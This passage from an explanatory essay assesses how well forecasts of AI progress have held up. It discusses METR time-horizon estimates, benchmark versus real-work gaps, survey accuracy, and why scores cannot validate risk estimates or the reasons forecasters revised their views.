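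AI also seems to have sped up after many of these forecasts. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic covers the period since October 2025, and Lifland and colleagues called the part of the speedup due to AI itself "very unexpected". Someone who switched to a later date in August could have judged the evidence well and then been unlucky. Forecasts from mid-2025 were too low on the resolved questions, but those results can't show how much of the error came from disappointment.

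### What nobody can score yet

Most resolved questions concern revenue or tasks that a computer can check, and AI looks weaker on other work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

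Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. One extrapolation put the 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real research tasks inside OpenAI, which implies about 12 minutes for those tasks. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, if forecasters had predicted success on everyday research instead of benchmarks, many who now look too cautious might look too optimistic.

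Accuracy on benchmarks is also weak evidence of whose AGI date is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two people could predict every benchmark score correctly and still disagree about how much the scores matter. The 2022 tournament has a question that will resolve in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, but only five experts answered.

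Estimates of catastrophic risk are even further from being tested. In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The closest thing to a scored risk forecast is the AI Digest question on whether OpenAI would rate its models' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "high". The median forecast was 30%. Epoch AI counted the answer as yes, which took some judgement because OpenAI had changed its rating system during the year. The result also doesn't show that anyone's p(doom) was too low, because a model can have a dangerous ability without causing a catastrophe.

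A good score also can't show why someone revised their forecast. Suppose two people move their forecast for olympiad gold from 2030 to 2025, one after studying new training methods and the other after reading an exciting headline. Both get the same score. Since AI advanced faster than most forecasts predicted between 2022 and 2026, people who moved their forecasts to earlier dates in those years tended to score well, whatever their reason.

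Scoring the same person on many different questions helps distinguish general excitement about AI from a considered belief that it is advancing quickly, because an excited person should also forecast too much progress where progress is slow. In the AI Digest survey, people who gave high forecasts on one question tended to give high forecasts on most of the others. Either excitement or considered belief would produce that pattern.
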